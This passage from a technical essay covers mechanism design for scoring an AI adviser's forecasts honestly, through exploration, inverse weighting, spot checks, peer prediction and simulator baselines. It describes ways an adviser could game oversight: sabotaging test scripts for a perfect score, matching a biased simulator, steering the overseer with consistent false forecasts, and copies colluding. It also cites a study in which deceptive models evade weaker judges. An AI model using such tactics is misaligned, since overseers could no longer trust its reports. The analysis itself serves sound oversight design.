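Research on adaptive experiments studies a more general version of this trade-off, between regret (the losses from taking inferior actions) and the accuracy of the estimated gaps. *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* (Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2023) characterises the designs in which neither can improve without making the other worse. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) extends this to choices that combine several basic actions. One of its algorithms picks completely at random in round t with probability 1/(2t^α), where the experimenter sets α from 0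 to ½. Over 10,000 rounds, α = 0 gives 5,000 random picks and α = ½ gives about 100. But with α = ½ the bound on the error of the estimated gaps is ten times as large, so the bound on the squared error is a hundred times as large. A fiftieth of the random picks therefore guarantees a hundredth of the precision, so the guaranteed precision is again proportional to the amount of exploration, to within a factor of two.

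### What better statistics can and cannot save

Two theoretical results limit how much a better analysis of the same log can help. Both concern the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee.

Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, divide the variance of the inverse-weighted estimate into two parts:

variance = (V₁ + V₂) / n

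V₁ comes from luck in the outcomes. For example, a wipe that works 95% of the time may happen to fail. V₂ comes from luck in the draw, which may pick 80 wipes in a year or 120. In the server example, V₂ makes up three quarters of the 248. The overseer can avoid V₂ by averaging the scores for each response separately and then adding up the four averages, so that the number of wipes no longer matters. This amounts to dividing by the observed share of wipes instead of the announced one, so if 1.2% of faults ended in a wipe, each wipe gets a weight of 1/0.012. With enough data, the standard deviation falls from 16 points per fault to 8. The estimate improves even though the overseer discards a probability it knows exactly, a result that Li and colleagues call surprising.

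They prove that the worst-case squared error of any estimator is at least V₁/(4n), and that this lower bound rises to V₁/n as n grows. Each action contributes its outcome variance divided by its probability to V₁, so no method removes the 1/d. Of the 404 wipes, 400 come from V₁ and only 4 from the luck of the draw.

Their method relies on seeing the same situation many times. Real faults arrive with their own logs and load figures, and no two are quite alike. Wang and colleagues study this case, in which a context accompanies each decision and contexts rarely repeat. Without a reliable model of how outcomes depend on the context, they prove, no estimator can guarantee an error below

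(average of w²σ² + average of w²M²) / (700 × n)

where w is the ratio of target to logging probability, σ² bounds the variance of the outcomes and M bounds their average size. The second term plays the part of V₂, and here nothing removes it in the worst case. Plain inverse weighting already matches the bound up to a constant. The 700 makes the formula useless for planning, because it would let an overseer hope for an error far below anything it will get. What the theorem does settle is how the error depends on w, and so on d.

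Neither result rules out help from knowledge outside the log. An overseer with even a moderately good model of outcomes can subtract the predictable part of each score, which statisticians call a doubly robust correction.

### Data gathered at different probabilities

Exploration probabilities rarely stay fixed for years, and changing them can waste evidence the overseer has already collected. Suppose the overseer wipes 1% of servers in the first year and 0.1% in the second. The second year's estimate rests on about 10 wipes instead of 100, so its variance is ten times as large. Averaging the two years equally makes the estimate worse, with nearly three times the variance of the first year's alone. Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021) fix this in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* by giving less weight to observations from periods when the logging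 policy had drifted away from the target. If the overseer weights each year by the inverse of its variance, the combined estimate is a little better than the first year's, because it uses 110 wipes instead of 100.

They also warn against using a simple success rate when the overseer adjusts the probabilities based on earlier results. If the first few wipes happen to fail and the overseer cuts d, it gathers little data to correct the bad start. After a lucky start, it wipes more often and the extra data corrects the estimate, so the success rate is too low on average.

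The overseer may also have several sources of data. For example, two data centres might have the same mix of faults, but one wipes 1.9% of its servers and the other 0.1%. If each score is divided by its own centre's probability, the variance is about 526 times the variance factor of the score. If every score is divided by the average probability, 1%, the variance is 100 times that factor. *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (Biswas and Zhu, 2026) uses this kind of pooled weight, which earlier work had shown never does worse for a fixed mix of sources. Pooling is also safe for the adviser's incentives if the overseer fixes both probabilities in advance, because it then only makes a wipe count for more in one centre than in the other.

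### The best split of exploration

So far every inferior response has had the same probability, although a wipe costs a hundred times as much as a rollback. Write v for the variance factor of an action, meaning that its score has a variance of about v/d. The exploration cost per decision is the sum of d × Δ, and the summed variance is the sum of v/d. Multiplying all the probabilities by the same number moves the two in opposite directions and leaves their product alone. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the smallest value that the product can take:

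(sum of d × Δ) × (sum of v/d) ≥ (sum of √(v × Δ))²

The two sides are equal when d × Δ is proportional to v/d for every action, which means that

d is proportional to √(v/Δ)

If one action's gap is 100 times another's, its probability should be a tenth as large. For gaps of 1, 4 and 100 with v = 1, the square roots are 1, 2 and 10, so the bound is (1 + 2 + 10)² = 169. Equal probabilities give (1 + 4 + 100) × 3 = 315.

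To get the same summed variance as with 1% each, the overseer would use rollbacks for 4.33% of faults, rerouting for 2.17% and wipes for 0.43%. It would explore more than twice as often, but the cost would fall from 1.05 to 0.56 units per fault, or from 10,500 to about 5,600 a year.

Part of this saving comes from accepting a less precise wipe score, whose variance rises from 100 to 231, in exchange for more precision in the other rows. An overseer that needs every forecast to be equally accurate gains nothing, since it still needs 404 observations of each action. Equal probabilities are then best when the variance factors are equal, and the total is 404 × 105 = 42,420 units. The square-root split suits an overseer that cares about the table as a whole.

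The same square root appears in survey sampling, where statisticians have known since the 1930s to sample more variable groups more heavily. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) derives a version for recommendation systems. If rewards are 0 or 1, the best logging policy for evaluating a known target policy takes each action in proportion to its probability under the target policy times the square root of its chance of success. When nothing is known about the target policy or the rewards, the logging policy with the best worst case takes every action equally often. The formula does not account for losses from taking the actions.

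An overseer could estimate v from earlier forecasts, using v = 4p(1−p) + δ², but should do so cautiously. Douglas and colleagues show that using noisy predictions directly in the design always inflates the variance, and they recommend first pulling the predictions towards their common average. If the forecast for an action is 99.9%, the formula will give that action almost no exploration, so a mistake in the forecast will take longest to find.

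An overseer can reach the best split without calculating it in advance. Biswas and Zhu collect data one observation at a time from sources with different costs, each time choosing the source that offers the largest reduction in variance per unit of cost. Applied to single actions, this rule leads to the square-root split. After m observations, one more reduces the variance by about v/m². With 10 rollbacks, 5 reroutings and 1 wipe in the log, the reduction per unit of cost is proportional to 1/(100 × 1) for another rollback, 1/(25 × 4) for another rerouting and 1/(1 × 100) for another wipe, so the three are tied. Biswas and Zhu prove that their rule converges to the best allocation. In simulations and a test built on data from an AIDS drug trial, it beat standard ways of dividing the budget and stayed accurate when they stopped it early. This matters to an overseer whose exploration budget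 may disappear halfway through the year.

The overseer should still turn the rule's preferences into probabilities, because if it wipes exactly one server and then stops, the adviser knows that its later forecasts of what wiping would do won't be scored.

### Actions that never come up

The chance that an action with probability d doesn't happen once in n decisions is

(1 − d)ⁿ

At d = 1%, the chance that the overseer has never seen the action is 37% after 100 faults and 5% after 300. At d = 0.01%, it is still 37% after a year of 10,000 faults. As a rule of thumb, the overseer needs 3/d decisions to be 95% sure of seeing an action at least once, and 4.6/d to be 99% sure.

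Inverse weighting counts an action that never appears in the log as zero, which lowers the estimate. The estimate is right on average only because the action gets a large weight on the rare occasions when it does appear. An overseer with one year's log can't average over many such logs. It should list the actions that never came up, as Li and colleagues suggest, because those are where an estimate built from success rates is biased.

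The problem becomes severe when there are many actions. Li and colleagues prove that with K actions and no more than √K observations, any estimator's error can be as large as it would be with no data. For example, with 10,000 actions and 100 decisions, some set of 100 actions has a combined probability of at most 1%, so there is at least a 37% chance that the log contains none of them. If it contains none and the target policy uses only those actions, any estimate of the policy's value is a guess.

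When d is exactly zero for an action, waiting doesn't help, because the error that action causes doesn't shrink as the log grows. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) calls such actions deficient and points out that they include every action introduced after the log was made.

Even so, someone who wants only an accurate estimate may prefer to leave rare actions out, because the bias from omitting an action is bounded, while the variance from including it at a tiny probability is not. Douglas and colleagues prove that including an action is sure to improve accuracy if its probability exceeds roughly 1/(success rate × number of decisions). For wiping, that is about 0.01%, or one wipe a year. Below that level, omitting the action may give the smaller error. But setting the smallest probabilities to zero also removes the reason to be honest about those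 actions, even though the estimates may well look better.

### Many similar actions

A company that automates its repairs may have 500 scripts to choose from instead of four responses. Checking the forecasts for all of them, at 404 observations each, would take 202,000 exploratory repairs. If the company explores on a tenth of its 10,000 yearly faults, this would take 202 years, so it has to use observations of one script as evidence about others.

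The simplest way to reduce the number of decisions needed is to shorten the list of options. Douglas and colleagues simulated a recommender with 10,000 items and a target policy that chose among the 10 best. In their simulation, 1,000 observations from a logging policy that concentrated on the 10 items with the highest rough estimates were as informative as 100,000 from uniform logging. An overseer can also use a shortlist, as long as it chooses the shortlist before asking for forecasts.

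The alternative is to keep every script and pool similar ones. The usual method, marginalised inverse weighting, describes each action by a few features or assigns it to a group, then divides by the group's probability instead of the action's. Suppose the 500 scripts fall into ten groups of 50. If each script has a 0.02% chance, each group has a 1% chance, and the largest weight drops from 5,000 to 100. The ten groups need 4,040 observations in total, which takes 4 years instead of 202.

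*Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Chandak, Liu and Lee, 2025) sets out the two assumptions this needs. Every group that the target policy uses must have some chance of appearing in the log, and once the context and the group are known, the particular action must make no further difference to the outcome. The second assumption fails when, for example, a group holds a gentle restart that works 80% of the time and a forced restart that works 60% of the time. If the log contains equal numbers of each, the pooled estimate for either is 70%, and more data won't correct it. Checking for such differences uses up many of the runs that pooling saves. It takes about 50 runs of each script to see the gap between 80% and 60% at two standard errors, and about 200 to tell them apart comfortably.

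 With 500 scripts, even 50 runs each comes to 25,000.

Finer groups reduce this bias but bring back the variance, because a group with one member is a single action. Chandak and colleagues train a network to balance the two, and let the grouping depend on the context because the same dose of adrenaline can save one patient and kill another. They tested the method on 10,000 records from a fashion retailer's website with 240 possible recommendations. It beat plain inverse weighting in more than 75% of 30 runs. Its squared error was less than a tenth as large in about 40% of runs, and less than a hundredth as large in about 20%. Pooling didn't help in up to a quarter of runs, and an overseer with a single log can't tell whether it helped in its own case.

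Pooling also gives no way to choose within a group, because the pooled weights treat every action in the best group as equally good (*Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, 2025). Some later methods therefore use the weights to choose the group and a predictive model to choose within it. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes another method, which drops fixed groups and averages each action with its nearest neighbours. *Clustering Context in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2025) pools similar situations instead of similar actions. For server faults, that would mean treating all memory leaks as one kind of fault. This would restore the repetition that Li and colleagues' method needs, but would introduce bias if the leaks differ.

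Pooling scores requires more care than pooling estimates. If the overseer scores the forecast for the gentle restart on the results of both restarts, the adviser does best to report 70% for each, even if it knows that one is more likely to work. The overseer can avoid this by asking a question that matches the data, namely how likely a fix is if a script is drawn at random from this group with these probabilities. The adviser then does best to answer honestly, and each group needs only its own 404 observations. But the adviser has no incentive to reveal which script in the group is better, so the overseer should group scripts only if it would be content to use any of them.

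Pooling can even produce estimates for actions that have never been tried. Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions*, treat an action as a combination of features, such as the characters, title position and title size of a film's thumbnail. If the log contains every feature, and each adds a fixed amount to the result, we can estimate the value of a new combination by adding those amounts. Suppose a soft restart works 60% of the time, a hard restart 70%, and a soft restart with a cleared cache 75%. A hard restart with a cleared cache should then work 85% of the time. But if a hard restart already clears the cache, the true figure is 70%. Kishimoto and colleagues allow for such interactions among a few chosen features, provided the log covers every combination of them.

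They combined this estimator with a standard one for the actions already in the log. On data from a video app, with 117 actions, the combination matched the standard method's overall results while picking out good new actions, which the standard method never chose. A plain regression on the features did no better than chance on the new actions.

None of this gives an adviser a reason to be honest about an action the overseer never takes. If the overseer scores forecasts for the hard restart with a cleared cache against the 85% estimate, an adviser gets the best score by reporting 85%, whatever it believes.

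## Verify some forecasts without taking the action

An overseer can score a forecast about wiping a server without wiping the live one if it has another way to find out what a wipe would have done. Several methods can provide this information, but each can give misleading results.

| Check | Example for a wipe | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Small pilot | Wipe one of twenty machines with the same fault | One machine may recover where twenty would not |
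| Trial on a copy | Copy the faulty server to a spare machine and wipe that | The copy may lack the cause of the fault, such as a bad disk |
| Past case | Look up a similar fault in which engineers did wipe the server | They may have wiped only the hardest cases, or the adviser may already know the result |
| Proof or calculation | Work out that restoring the data takes three hours, so a wipe can't succeed within one | It settles only the clear-cut cases |
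| Expert review | Ask an engineer whether a wipe would have worked | The engineer may be wrong |

### Counting checks as observations

Suppose the overseer takes an action with probability d and, when it doesn't, checks the forecast for that action with probability q. It then sees an outcome for the action with probability

m = d + (1 − d)q

The overseer scores the row whenever it sees an outcome, from either source, and divides by m instead of d. If the check draws from the same distribution of outcomes as the real action, and E(s) is the average unweighted score, the row contributes

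(d × E(s) + (1 − d)q × E(s)) / m = E(s)

This is what the row contributed under randomisation alone, so the adviser still does best only by reporting honestly. But the rewards are smaller. With d = 1% and q = 5%, m is 5.95%, and the adviser earns about 17 points instead of 99.5 for a successful wipe that it forecast at 95%.

The overseer no longer has to give every action some chance of being taken, only every row some chance of being seen, so d can be zero as long as q is above zero. The overseer can therefore rule out wiping live servers and still reward an honest forecast of what wiping them would do. The same goes for an action that might ruin the company, as long as testing it could not.

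The overseer must log both probabilities before it draws. It may check odd-looking forecasts more often than others, provided it logs the higher probability.

Copies also let an overseer see two outcomes for the same fault, which real actions don't. *Elicitation for Aggregation* (Frongillo, Chen and Kash, 2014) proves that one independent sample lets an overseer learn an adviser's forecast for that sample and nothing more. With two samples, the overseer can also ask how likely they are to match. Suppose two advisers both give a wipe a 50% chance of curing a fault. One thinks that wipes fail at random half the time, so two wipes of the same server would match with probability 50%. The other thinks that wiping either always cures this fault or never does, so two wipes would certainly match and a single test wipe would show which is true.

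### Check where it costs less than the gap

If a check costs k units, and taking the action costs the gap Δ, the row costs dΔ + (1 − d)qk per decision. Since (1 − d)q equals m − d, this is

cost per decision = m × k + d × (Δ − k)

For a fixed m, the cost rises with d when the check's cost k is less than the gap Δ, and falls with d when k is greater. So the overseer should only check actions where k is less than Δ, and only explore those where k is greater. The row then costs m times the smaller of k and Δ. The overseer has no reason to mix checking and exploration unless it doubts the check.

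Rollbacks and rerouting have gaps of only 1 and 4, so the overseer should do them some of the time. Wiping has a gap of 100, so the overseer should test it on a spare machine instead. Suppose each test costs 5 units. Testing 10% of faults would then cost an average of 0.5 units per fault, half the cost of wiping 1% of live servers, and would produce ten times as many observations. The overseer would collect 404 observations, enough to expose a 10-point error, in about five months instead of four years.

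A test bench may also have a fixed cost. Each real wipe replaced with a test saves 95 units, so a bench that replaces 100 wipes a year is worth having if its fixed cost is less than 9,500 units a year.

Overseers are often limited by the number of checks they can run rather than by the expense. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) studies how to award goods when only a fixed number of claims can be checked. Its best scheme gives priority to high claims and adds a lottery, but it leaves open how to spread the checks over decisions that arrive one at a time. Spreading them is simpler when the purpose is to score forecasts. An overseer who can run 500 test wipes a year and faces 10,000 faults should check each fault with a probability just under 5%, instead of using up the tests on the first 500. If several actions need the same test bench, the overseer should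 first test those with the largest Δ − k, because each check saves that amount.

### Biased checks

Suppose a wipe really works with probability p, but the check reports success with probability p + β. The adviser's average score is a weighted mixture of what it earns on real trials and on checks. With a proper score, its best report is the same mixture of the two probabilities:

best report = p + β × (1 − d)q / m

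The fraction is the share of observations that come from checks. Suppose wiping works 95% of the time, but only 80% of the time on the old test machine. If d and q are both 1%, about half the observations come from checks, and the adviser's best report is 87.5%. If q rises to 10%, its best report is 81.4%. If d also falls to 0.1%, its best report is 80.1%, which is almost purely a forecast of the test machine.

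*Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) proposes a market in which arbiters vote on whether an event occurred and each share pays the fraction who voted yes. Traders therefore forecast the vote rather than the event. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether the Democratic candidate leads the polls, and 10% of the arbiters read only news sources that always put the Republican ahead. A share then pays at most 90 cents, however large the Democrat's lead.

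If the overseer knows how often the checker is wrong, it can correct the score. Say an engineer rejects 10% of the wipes that would have worked and approves 20% of those that would have failed. The overseer replaces the engineer's verdict v, which is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, with

y = (v − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.1)

An approval then counts as y = 1.14 and a rejection as y = −0.29. If a wipe has a 95% chance of working, the engineer approves it 86.5% of the time, so y averages 0.95. The quadratic score for two outcomes can be written as 1 − 2(y − 2yr + r²), where r is the forecast. This is linear in y, so the expected score depends only on the average of y, and an honest forecast is again the best report.

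The correction adds noise, so exposing a 10-point error in this forecast takes about 385 reviews, compared with 80 wipes or faithful tests. If a test costs 5 units, a review has to cost about 1 unit or less for the total cost to be no higher. The overseer also needs cases with both a verdict and a real outcome to estimate the error rates, so it still needs some real trials unless the tests are faithful.

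This works only if the adviser can't influence the verdict. An engineer who reads a forecast of 95% before judging will approve more often, so reviewers should not see the forecast. Freeman and colleagues worry about arbiters who hold a stake in the market, and suggest assigning arbiters only after trading closes, so that a manipulator can't target a particular market. An overseer can likewise pick the reviewer after the forecast table is final.

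### Costly verification in mechanism design

Since Robert Townsend's work in 1979, economists have studied when to pay to verify a claim. They usually study a claimant who wants something rather than a forecaster who wants a high score, so their results are most useful when an adviser gains from the decision itself.

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers someone who must give one prize to one of several claimants, can't charge for it, and can pay to learn any claimant's true value. The paper proves that the best scheme has a default winner and a threshold. The default winner gets the prize unchecked unless another claimant's reported value, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds the threshold. In that case, the claimant with the highest reported value minus checking cost is checked, and wins if the report is true.

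Suppose each type of repair has its own AI adviser that wants its repair chosen, the repairs' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a check costs 0.08. The threshold is 0.32 after subtracting the cost of a check, so the default repair goes ahead unless another adviser claims a value above 0.40. No adviser gains by lying, because the default wins whatever its adviser reports if all the other claims are low, and otherwise the overseer checks the winning claim. The scheme saves money by checking only claims that would change the decision. This suits an overseer who only needs a good repair, but one who wants an honest table of forecasts must also check rows that don't affect the decision.

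Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, ask how few audits are enough. Students mark their own home exams, and the teacher can retest some of them. The teacher picks a floor γ and gives that grade, without an audit, to anyone who reports less. A student who reports a higher grade t faces an audit with probability

(t − γ) / (t + ξ)

where −ξ is the lowest grade the teacher may give a cheat. With a floor of 60% and a lowest grade of zero, a third of the students who report 90% face a retest. A student who lies about this expects 2/3 × 90% = 60%, exactly the floor. If the teacher can go down to −100%, about 16% of them face a retest. Meir and colleagues prove that no scheme does better on both audits and accuracy if it makes honesty the best policy and never punishes an honest student.

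A limit on punishment sets a minimum number of audits, just as the payment cap sets a minimum amount of exploration. However, the result assumes that a retest reveals the student's true level, and a single wipe doesn't reveal whether its chance of success was 95% or 80%. For noisy retests, the paper also uses proper scoring rules, and gets schemes that work well but may not be optimal.

Researchers have also studied which lies a check can catch. Under partial verification, some lies are impossible. In scheduling, for example, a worker can pretend to be slower than they are but not faster (*Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, 2014). *Mechanism Design*, by Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues, moves from this model to probabilistic verification, in which the probability of catching a liar depends on both the truth and the lie.

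*Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2019) points out that this probability also depends on which test the overseer picks. It shows that, for each claim, the overseer should use the test that honest claimants pass most easily relative to everyone else. The paper also assumes that anyone can fail a test on purpose. This matters if the adviser writes the script for the test wipe, because it could forecast certain failure, write a broken script and earn a perfect score of 1, when an honest forecast earns 0.905 on average. Someone else should therefore write and run the tests.

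### Spot checks against peer prediction

Peer prediction scores each report against other people's reports, so it needs no outcomes. The argument that no formula can reward honesty about an action that never happens doesn't apply to it, because two advisers who disagree about wiping may also expect different reports from their peers. But honesty is an adviser's best choice only if the others are honest too.

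*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) argues that this is a serious weakness. Its example is students who grade each other's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or just glance at its grammar, which takes less effort. A scheme that uses only the grades can't tell which the student did. If the students agree about grammar as much as they agree about quality, the scheme rewards them equally for either, so they are all better off glancing at the grammar. The paper proves that every such scheme fails in this way in some setting, unless its designer knows in advance how the students' impressions are distributed.

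Rewarding agreement can favour a shallow judgement over a deeper one. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) describes graders who judge an essay's writing correctly 90% of the time and its quality 70% of the time. Two graders who look at the writing agree on 82% of essays, while two who look at the quality agree on only 58%, so they earn more by judging the writing. Experts can also do better by hiding what they know. Asked which American state is closest to Africa, most people guess Florida. An expert who knows that it is Maine, but expects to be compared with them, does best to answer Florida. The paper's remedy is to ask experts to predict the less informed answers as well as give their own. This works if experts know what non-experts think, and if the designer knows or can learn which kind of information is deeper.

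Gao and colleagues prefer spot checks. With probability p, a teaching assistant grades the essay and the student earns a reward for matching that grade. Otherwise the student gets a fixed payment. If a careful grade earns g more than a skimmed one when there is a check, and the effort costs c, honesty is the best strategy whatever the other students do as long as

p ≥ c / g

For example, if careful reading takes effort worth 0.05 points and earns 0.5 more points when an essay is checked, the assistant must grade 10% of the essays. Gao and colleagues prove that, for all the peer prediction schemes of this kind they knew of, using peer prediction for the other 90% never lowers the required rate. It can raise the rate, because the spot checks then have to outweigh the reward for skimming when everyone else does.

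This minimum assumes a fixed reward per check. Dividing the reward by p removes the minimum, as long as the resulting payment doesn't exceed the cap. An AI adviser has a similar incentive to avoid reading logs if its training penalises long reasoning.

Peer prediction did well in a recent test on language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a separate small model, the expert, to predict another participant's answer:

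score = ln(probability of the other answer, given this one) − ln(probability without it)

If reading one answer raises the expert's probability for the other from 20% to 60%, the first answer scores ln 3, or about 1.10. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 in 85 fields, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. They trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. The second step restored most of the accuracy lost in the first, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from a conventional AI judge with 7 billion parameters, which rated each answer directly, worked less well.

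Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores could tell honest answers from deceptive ones. AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over 100 times, and improved as the gap widened. This is strong evidence against using a weak model to review a stronger adviser's forecasts, but weaker evidence that peer prediction could replace checking forecasts against outcomes. Only one of the four participants in the training experiment was told to lie, and the main theorems cover a participant who deviates alone, not several who collude. The questions also had definite answers that honest models often know, whereas copies of an adviser may share a mistake. If every copy wrongly believes that wiping works 95% of the time, their answers will predict each other very well.

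### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies the same idea to a market. Forecasters take turns revising a public forecast, as in the energy company's market, but the market has a small fixed chance of closing after each revision. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else earns more the closer they moved the forecast to the final one. If someone raises it from 50% to 80% and it ends at 90%, they earn 0.9 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.33. Such a market could forecast the result of wiping a server even if no one wipes one.

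An early forecaster could mislead the later ones and profit from their mistake. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that such a lie is unprofitable if enough forecasters with fresh, independent information come afterwards, because their information reduces its effect on the final forecast. By their bound, if each forecaster has a clue that is right 80% of the time, 21 later forecasters are enough to keep the lie's expected effect below 1 percentage point. That number rises to 149 if the clues are right 60% of the time. The proof also assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and reasons perfectly.

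The market discourages empty agreement better than a plain reward for matching does, because traders earn money by improving the forecast, and nobody earns anything if everyone repeats the same one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) still expresses scepticism, comparing such a market to a bubble because its shares have no underlying value. The paper discusses one market that was settled using its final prices because the replications it was meant to forecast took too long. The prices predicted 75% of the replication results correctly, but the traders thought they were in an ordinary market, so this isn't evidence that the design works. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their market either, and they call for experiments.

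The theorem gives more reason for optimism than the bubble comparison suggests, but AI advisers fit its conditions badly. A hundred copies of one model that read the same logs share a single clue. The forecasters would need different evidence, such as software logs for one and disk sensors for another, and few faults have 21 independent sources of evidence. An overseer with trusted reviewers can instead have them forecast last, which Srinivasan and colleagues note is enough to make all the earlier forecasters honest. The market then depends on expert review and is subject to the reviewers' biases.

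### Consistency between forecasts

We can detect some errors from the forecasts alone, without taking the action. If an adviser gives a wipe a 60% chance of working within half an hour and a 50% chance of working within an hour, at least one of the figures is wrong.

The overseer can create more of these tests by breaking a question into parts. Suppose the adviser gives a wipe a 95% chance of working. It also gives a 90% chance that the disk is healthy, and forecasts that a wipe works 98% of the time on a healthy disk and 68% of the time on a failing one. These forecasts are consistent, since 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.95. Changing the 68% to 50% would make them inconsistent. An engineer can also easily inspect the disk after every fault, so the overseer can score the forecast about the disk's health each time. Only the two forecasts about wipes on healthy and failing disks need wipes or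 tests to score.

True probabilities are always consistent, so a penalty for inconsistency never punishes an adviser for reporting accurate beliefs. But an adviser can easily make false forecasts consistent. It passes if it answers 50% to all four questions about the disk and the wipe, or if it lowers every forecast for restarts to 40% to steer the overseer towards rerouting. Consistency checks therefore catch careless advisers but not strategic ones. The overseer can still use them to choose which tables to test, by giving inconsistent ones a higher chance of a test wipe.

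## Use a simulator to reduce noise, not to set the reward

A simulator predicts the effects of an action without anyone having to take it. For server faults, it might be a program that models the company's machines. For a price change, it might be a language model that answers questions in place of customers. A simulator can easily cover every action on every fault, so an overseer may want to use it instead of wiping real servers.

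Suppose the overseer stops wiping live servers and instead scores forecasts about wiping against simulated wipes. The exploration cost falls from 10,500 units a year to 500. But if a simulated wipe works 80% of the time and a real one 95%, the adviser maximizes its reward by reporting 80%. The overseer is then rewarding the adviser for predicting the simulator's results, which the overseer could get by running the simulator itself.

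Scoring against a substitute for the truth can work in principle. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes rules that build the substitute from other forecasters' predictions. Honesty stays optimal if the resulting score is right on average. A simulator would have to meet that condition for every kind of fault, and the overseer can check this only by wiping some servers.

### The simulator as a baseline

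The simulator is safe to use if the overseer keeps exploring and treats the predictions only as a starting point. For each action b, the overseer works out the score ŝ(b) that the adviser's forecast would earn on average if the simulator were right. The adviser receives all these predicted scores, plus a correction for the action a that the overseer really took:

S = (sum of ŝ(b) over all actions) + (s(P(a), ω) − ŝ(a)) / R(P, a)

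The overseer takes action a with probability R(P, a), so the correction for that action averages E(s) − ŝ(a), where E(s) is the row's true expected score. Adding the simulator's estimate ŝ(a) gives E(s), the same average as plain inverse weighting. As long as every action has some chance of being taken, the honest table is still the adviser's only best report, however bad the simulator is.

Suppose again that the simulator gives a wipe an 80% chance of working, the true chance is 95%, and the overseer wipes 1% of servers. The rewards for the wiping row are then as follows.

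| What happens | Honest forecast of 95% | Simulator's forecast of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No wipe | 0.635 | 0.68 |
| A wipe works | 36.6 | 24.7 |
| A wipe fails | −143.4 | −95.3 |
| Average | 0.905 | 0.86 |

Copying the simulator earns 0.045 points more on each of the 99% of faults without a wipe, but the total loss on faults with a wipe is twice the total gain on the others. The largest loss for an honest forecast has also grown, from 80.5 points to 143.4, which matters if the overseer has capped the payments.

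This correction is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, use it to measure the accuracy of forecasts about a single action. They apply it to a model that predicts heart disease in people who don't take statins. Their formula adds the predicted squared error to a weighted correction, as above. They have to estimate each patient's chance of going without statins, whereas an overseer that randomises can read the probability from its log.

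### Keep the adviser's report out of the baseline

With plain inverse weighting, the adviser's best report was still the honest one when an engineer cancelled half the wipes at random. With the baseline above, the same cancellations move the best report to 87.5%, halfway between the truth and the simulator's forecast. The correction is applied only half as often as it should be, so the row's expected reward is half the true expected score plus half the score the simulator predicts.

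Capping the weights does the same. With a cap of 20 and a 1% chance of a wipe, the reward includes only a fifth of the correction, and the best report falls to 83%. Wang and colleagues propose an estimator called SWITCH, which uses only the model's prediction where the weights are too large. It often estimates the value of a policy much more accurately than older methods, but it would make a poor reward because it would score the adviser's forecasts for the rarest actions entirely against the simulator.

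Chance can have a similar effect during training. In a batch of faults that happens to contain no wipe, the simulator's forecast gets more reward than the honest one. Honest forecasts get more reward on average in the long run, but if few wipes have occurred, training may push the model towards the simulator's forecast before there are enough to correct it.

All three problems arise because ŝ depends on what the adviser reports. The overseer can avoid them by calculating ŝ from a fixed reference table, such as last month's forecasts, instead of the current one. The baseline still cancels, and when there is a fault without a wipe, the reward for that row is now the same whatever the adviser reports about wiping. If the log is wrong by a constant factor, the row again counts for more or less than it should, but this doesn't bias the forecast towards the simulator. If the reference table is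 close to the current one, the reward is nearly as steady as before.

The simulator can learn from earlier faults, as Zhan and colleagues' prediction model does, but the overseer must finalize the simulator's prediction for the current fault before the outcome is known. A simulator given the outcome would predict it too well, and the correction would shrink towards zero.

### How much noise the baseline removes

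Zhan and colleagues give the variance of a doubly robust estimate for one action, for a given kind of case:

variance = σ² / e + (1/e − 1) × (simulator's error)²

Here e is the probability of the action, σ² is the variance of its outcome, and the simulator's error is the distance between its predicted average and the true one. Having no simulator is the same as predicting zero. The formula gives the following figures when the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the action has a 1% chance.

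| True success rate | Noise from the outcomes | Further noise without a simulator | Total without | Total with a perfect simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 24.75 | 49.75 | 25 |
| 90% | 9 | 80.19 | 89.19 | 9 |

A "perfect" simulator here has the right success rate but does not predict how each wipe will turn out. The overseer can reduce the remaining noise from the outcomes only by running more real trials. To halve the 25, it has to wipe twice as many servers.

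A bad simulator increases the variance. If wipes worked only 10% of the time and the simulator predicted 50%, the variance would be 25, compared with 10 without a simulator. The overseer can guard against this by multiplying the predictions by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen from earlier data. The scaled predictions cancel just as the full ones do.

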